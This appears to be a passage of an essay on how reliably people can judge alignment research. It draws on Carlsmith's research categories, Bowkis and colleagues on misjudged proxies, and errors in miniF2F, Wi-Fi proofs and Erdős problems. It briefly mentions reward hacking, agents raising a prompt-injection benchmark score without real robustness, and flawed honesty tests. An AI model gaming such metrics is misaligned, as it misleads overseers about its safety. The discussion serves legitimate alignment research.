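Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and helped run the April study of automated researchers, described research tasks in 2024 as ranging from crisp, where experts can verify success, to fuzzy, where they may disagree. In April 2026 he wrote that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for having agents study how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Progress on that problem would let agents work on fuzzier questions, where people can provide only weak supervision.

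Bowkis and colleagues also distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well from those they judge badly. People reliably recognize a bus in a picture, for example, even though it is hard to define what makes a picture show one. A task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the results is systematically wrong. By this standard, checking a mathematical statement against its source is moderately hard. Experts overlook errors, but other mathematicians can see an error, such as an omitted equality case, once somebody points it out.

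Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They check whether a clear metric improved | Lowering a model's rate of reward hacking |
| Normal science | They ask whether the experiment was sound, the hypothesis fits the data, or the mathematics is right | Testing whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's abilities |
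| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it, with no experiment or proof to settle the matter | Formulating the problem of eliciting latent knowledge |

The categories depend on the available evidence, not on how much insight the work needs. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He thinks people have been fairly good at evaluating normal science and much worse at evaluating conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely, as in philosophy and politics.

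One topic can involve normal science, raising a score, and conceptual work. Burns and colleagues did normal science when they tested whether a strong model could learn from a weak one. Agents could then try to raise a score, the performance gap recovered. Whether this number represents people supervising a superhuman AI is a conceptual question that no score can settle. Carlsmith also classes formalizing defendability against backdoors as conceptual work, although mathematicians can rely on proofs when they work on the resulting subproblems. Writing a problem statement turns some of the work into a kind that people evaluate well, but they still have to judge the statement itself by thinking about it.

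Carlsmith is still hopeful that experiments can improve this judgement. He suggests planting subtle mistakes in conceptual arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether those people do better with help from AI. Researchers could do the same with problem statements by removing a necessary condition and seeing who notices. These tests would measure how well reviewers find the kinds of error testers thought to plant.

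### The argument that people judge proxies badly

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful. They argue that one of the most important tasks people judge badly is deciding how much they can infer about the AI that matters from a result on a proxy, such as an honesty test. Scientists in other fields have made similar errors, such as the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments eventually corrected them. In alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake.

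Using AI agents could make these errors harder to find. Training agents on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. A flaw in a metric also affects every later study that tries to improve scores on it. People still write most metrics, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to write their own eventually, with flaws that are harder to spot.

They also argue that people can reach a wrong conclusion by combining correct results. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten use the same proxy, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the proxy is unrelated to the flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10 per cent. People made a related error with the Wi-Fi proofs. Each proof was correct, but people treated the two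 together as evidence of a security property that the proofs didn't establish.

The paper supports its claim about human judgement mainly with historical examples and errors made by AI models, and doesn't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge a proxy. The mathematical audits provide some figures for an easier task. If experts left errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements of competition problems, even with the English version to compare against, alignment researchers probably do worse, by an unknown amount, when the purpose is a worry about AI systems that don't exist yet, though the competition benchmark may have had unusually little review.

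Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a partial answer in their study of ten kinds of misbehaviour. When researchers already understand a failure well, they can score a method on public benchmarks instead of judging whether the agents' research looks convincing. An agent then can't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper.

However, the people who wrote the benchmark relied on their own judgement that it measured deception or sycophancy. The miniF2F benchmark was also public, and a computer checked every proof, yet about four years passed before anyone compared all of its statements with their sources. Similarly, agents raised a model's score on one prompt injection benchmark without making the model more resistant in general. Adding more benchmarks, including hidden ones, makes it less likely that all of them share a flaw. Outsiders can also examine a public benchmark, and when Ospanov and colleagues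 corrected miniF2F, everyone who used it could benefit.

### Two views of precise statements

People who favour precise statements argue that precision exposes hidden assumptions to attack. ARC relied on this when it had a builder and a breaker argue over each proposal. The mathematical evidence supports this, since the auditors could identify the exact assumption that made one problem too easy and prove another statement false. Security researchers likewise used the existing proofs to work out which properties had survived KRACK, then added the missing behaviour to their model. It would be much harder to say exactly what was wrong with a vague promise that Wi-Fi was secure.

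But a statement that is open to attack may go unchallenged for a long time. The Wi-Fi weakness remained for over a decade, and the easy version of Erdős's problem for 28 years. Precision is also less help in finding omissions. A reader can question a condition on the page, but nothing in the handshake proofs would have prompted a reader to ask how many times a device installs its key. To find the weakness, Vanhoef had to think about what devices do when a message goes missing.

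The opposing view is that precise statements draw effort towards whatever people can score. The Erdős problems are good evidence for this. Attention to the Erdős problems website rose sharply after AI companies began announcing solutions, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues complain of misleading hype. Their own agent found five apparently new solutions, but their experts thought none deserved a research paper by itself. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

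The tools also limit which problems people can state. When the forum discussed problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main library had no definition of either of the two quantities in the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, so nobody could give the conjecture to a prover without first writing those definitions. Myers noted that this biases the library of formal conjectures heavily towards areas where the definitions already exist. This bias may be stronger in alignment, because researchers have not agreed on definitions of concepts such as knowledge or manipulation.

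The attempt on problem 124 still exposed an error that nobody had noticed, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues planned to propose corrected wording for the 50 problems that their agent had answered too literally. A badly stated problem can therefore lead to a better one if somebody investigates why the solution was so easy. The danger is greatest when people look only at the score, as users of miniF2F did each time they counted the proof of a simplified problem as a success.

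The Wi-Fi case is weaker evidence for the second view. The researchers who studied the handshake and the encryption separately chose questions they could answer, but the questions were also important, and a proof of the whole protocol would have needed both answers. Nothing in the case shows that the proofs kept anybody from looking for an attack.

In both fields, the people who found the errors could compare the statement with something else. The miniF2F auditors had the original competition papers, and Bloom had Erdős's earlier article. Vanhoef could show that an attacker could read data that should have been private, and manufacturers could fix their devices afterwards. An alignment researcher reviewing a statement about superhuman AI can't safely run that kind of demonstration. The statement's authors also may not have a fuller account of their purpose to compare it with, and Soares and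 colleagues had none when they wrote their five desiderata.
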